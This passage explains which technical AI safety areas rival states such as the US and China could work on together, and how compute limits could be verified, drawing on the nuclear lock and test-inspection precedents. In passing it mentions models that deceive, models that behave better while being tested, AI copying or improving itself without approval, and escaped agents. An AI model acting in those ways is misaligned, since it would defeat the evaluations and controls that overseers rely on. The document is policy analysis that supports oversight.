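A global framework would also need subjects on which rivals can safely work together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged four kinds of work by asking whether cooperation might:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere
- help the rival catch up or get ahead
- reveal other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid
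- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

They concluded that verification and common protocols were less difficult subjects than infrastructure and evaluations. The table gives their main reasons.

| Area | Example | Why it may be safe | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Checking how much computing power a training run used | It confirms a claim without improving the model | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security, or a partner may build in a way to cheat |
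| **Protocols** | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | It mostly writes down what both sides already know | States may push for rules that favor their own industries |
| **Infrastructure** | Sharing software or computers for safety research | Each side can see what the other does on a shared system | The same tools can help build more capable models |
| **Evaluations** | Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Measuring a model does not directly improve it | The test may reveal military secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

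Evaluations rank low, although they are among the easiest kinds of safety research for companies to share, because states have secrets that companies don't. A good test of whether a model could attack a power grid may require knowledge of that grid's weaknesses, and a test of whether it could help build a nuclear weapon requires knowledge of how to build one. Methods for drawing out a model's full ability during testing can also be used to improve the model. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements.

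The ranking covers only the risks of each kind of cooperation, not its benefits. Agreeing on the definition of an incident is very safe, but it would prevent fewer disasters than a joint method for detecting a deceptive model. All 22 researchers listed Western affiliations, so Chinese experts might rank the dangers differently. They might worry more about inspectors, because China has more to hide about how it obtains chips.

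The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a more varied group. It followed an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American developers and Chinese universities. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also favors work that helps everyone while giving away little competitive advantage, but it puts more weight on joint methods for assessing risk. The two lists are easy to reconcile because scientists can develop general methods of measurement together while governments keep questions about weapons to themselves.

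Agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both. Some of the ideas also come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023. They proposed in Beijing in 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, and they called for research on verification in Venice later that year. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes the dialogues, employs two of the researchers who worked with Bucknall.

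These scientists cannot make commitments for their governments, but they can find out which proposals the other side would take seriously before an official risks making one. Ordinary research also keeps researchers in the two countries in contact. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American AI researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country since 2017, though most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-authors.

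### The nuclear locks

The United States once helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, make nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s, American engineers were fitting weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that keep anyone without the code from setting off the bomb. The locks protected against rogue officers, thieves and mistakes. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the US government wanted Soviet weapons to have similar locks. In December 1962, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech.

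The Americans shared basic designs but kept the codes, the details of later locks and the workings of their warheads secret. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that the Americans could share these designs because the first locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. It is hard to establish how much Soviet engineers used the American ideas, because both countries kept their weapons secret and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to prevent unauthorized launches.

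Later locks were built deep into the warhead, so helping another country install them meant learning about its weapons or revealing one's own. American officials declined to share them with China in the 1990s. After 2001 the United States spent almost $100 million on training and equipment, such as night-vision goggles, to help Pakistan secure its weapons, but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same fear about jointly built tools for checking AI.

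The precedent supports sharing simple ideas more than complicated equipment. OpenAI's 2025 warning about penalizing a model's written reasoning takes a few sentences to explain, and a Chinese developer can test it on its own models without trusting OpenAI. China would find it much harder to accept a security chip designed in California.

The comparison with AI has an important limit, because a method that makes an AI system obey its users may also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful. The best research to share is therefore on methods that, like the locks, only prevent something from happening, such as ways to stop an escaped agent.

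### What could inspectors check?

American and Soviet scientists also showed that rivals can measure something dangerous without learning everything about it. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two sides disagreed over how to check compliance. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the size of the explosion from how fast the blast crushed the cable. The two governments agreed on inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

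Computing power is perhaps the nearest equivalent for AI. Suppose that inspectors count 10,000 chips in a data center, each able to carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that a training run typically uses 40 percent of that capacity. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the center can carry out

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days at the inspected site, so two states that had agreed to ban larger runs could be fairly confident that none had taken place there in the past six months. The inspectors would not need to see the model, its training data or the company's methods.

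Inspectors also would not need to visit every building. If a state had broken the agreement in 5 of 100 declared data halls, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If they chose 40, the chance would be 93 percent. Random visits would not detect violations at undeclared sites, so inspectors would also need satellite pictures, electricity records and some way to track chips. Even accurate records would not show how capable a model was, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

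| Promise | Possible check | Secrets at risk | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declare all large data centers** | Satellite pictures, power use | Few | Small or hidden sites |
| **Limit the size of training runs** | Counting chips, random visits, sealed meters | Hardware and security systems | More efficient training methods |
| **Release only models that pass a test** | Running the test in a sealed system | The questions, or the model itself | A model that behaves better during tests |
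| **Keep people in charge of military decisions** | Inspecting command systems | Some of a state's most important military secrets | A later change to the software |

A sealed testing system might reveal only whether a model passed. Nuclear experts designed a similar system for warheads in the late 1990s. Their device measured the radiation from a closed container, compared it with agreed values and showed a green or red light, while hiding the measurements. But both sides had to trust the device, and its builder could have programmed it to show green. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

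The Shenzhen promise on military AI is the hardest of the four to check, since a state could comply during an inspection and change its software the next day. But it may need less checking than the others, because a leader usually gains nothing from letting a machine start a war without permission. A government would be tempted to break it in a crisis, if it thought that waiting for a person to decide would leave too little time to defend itself.
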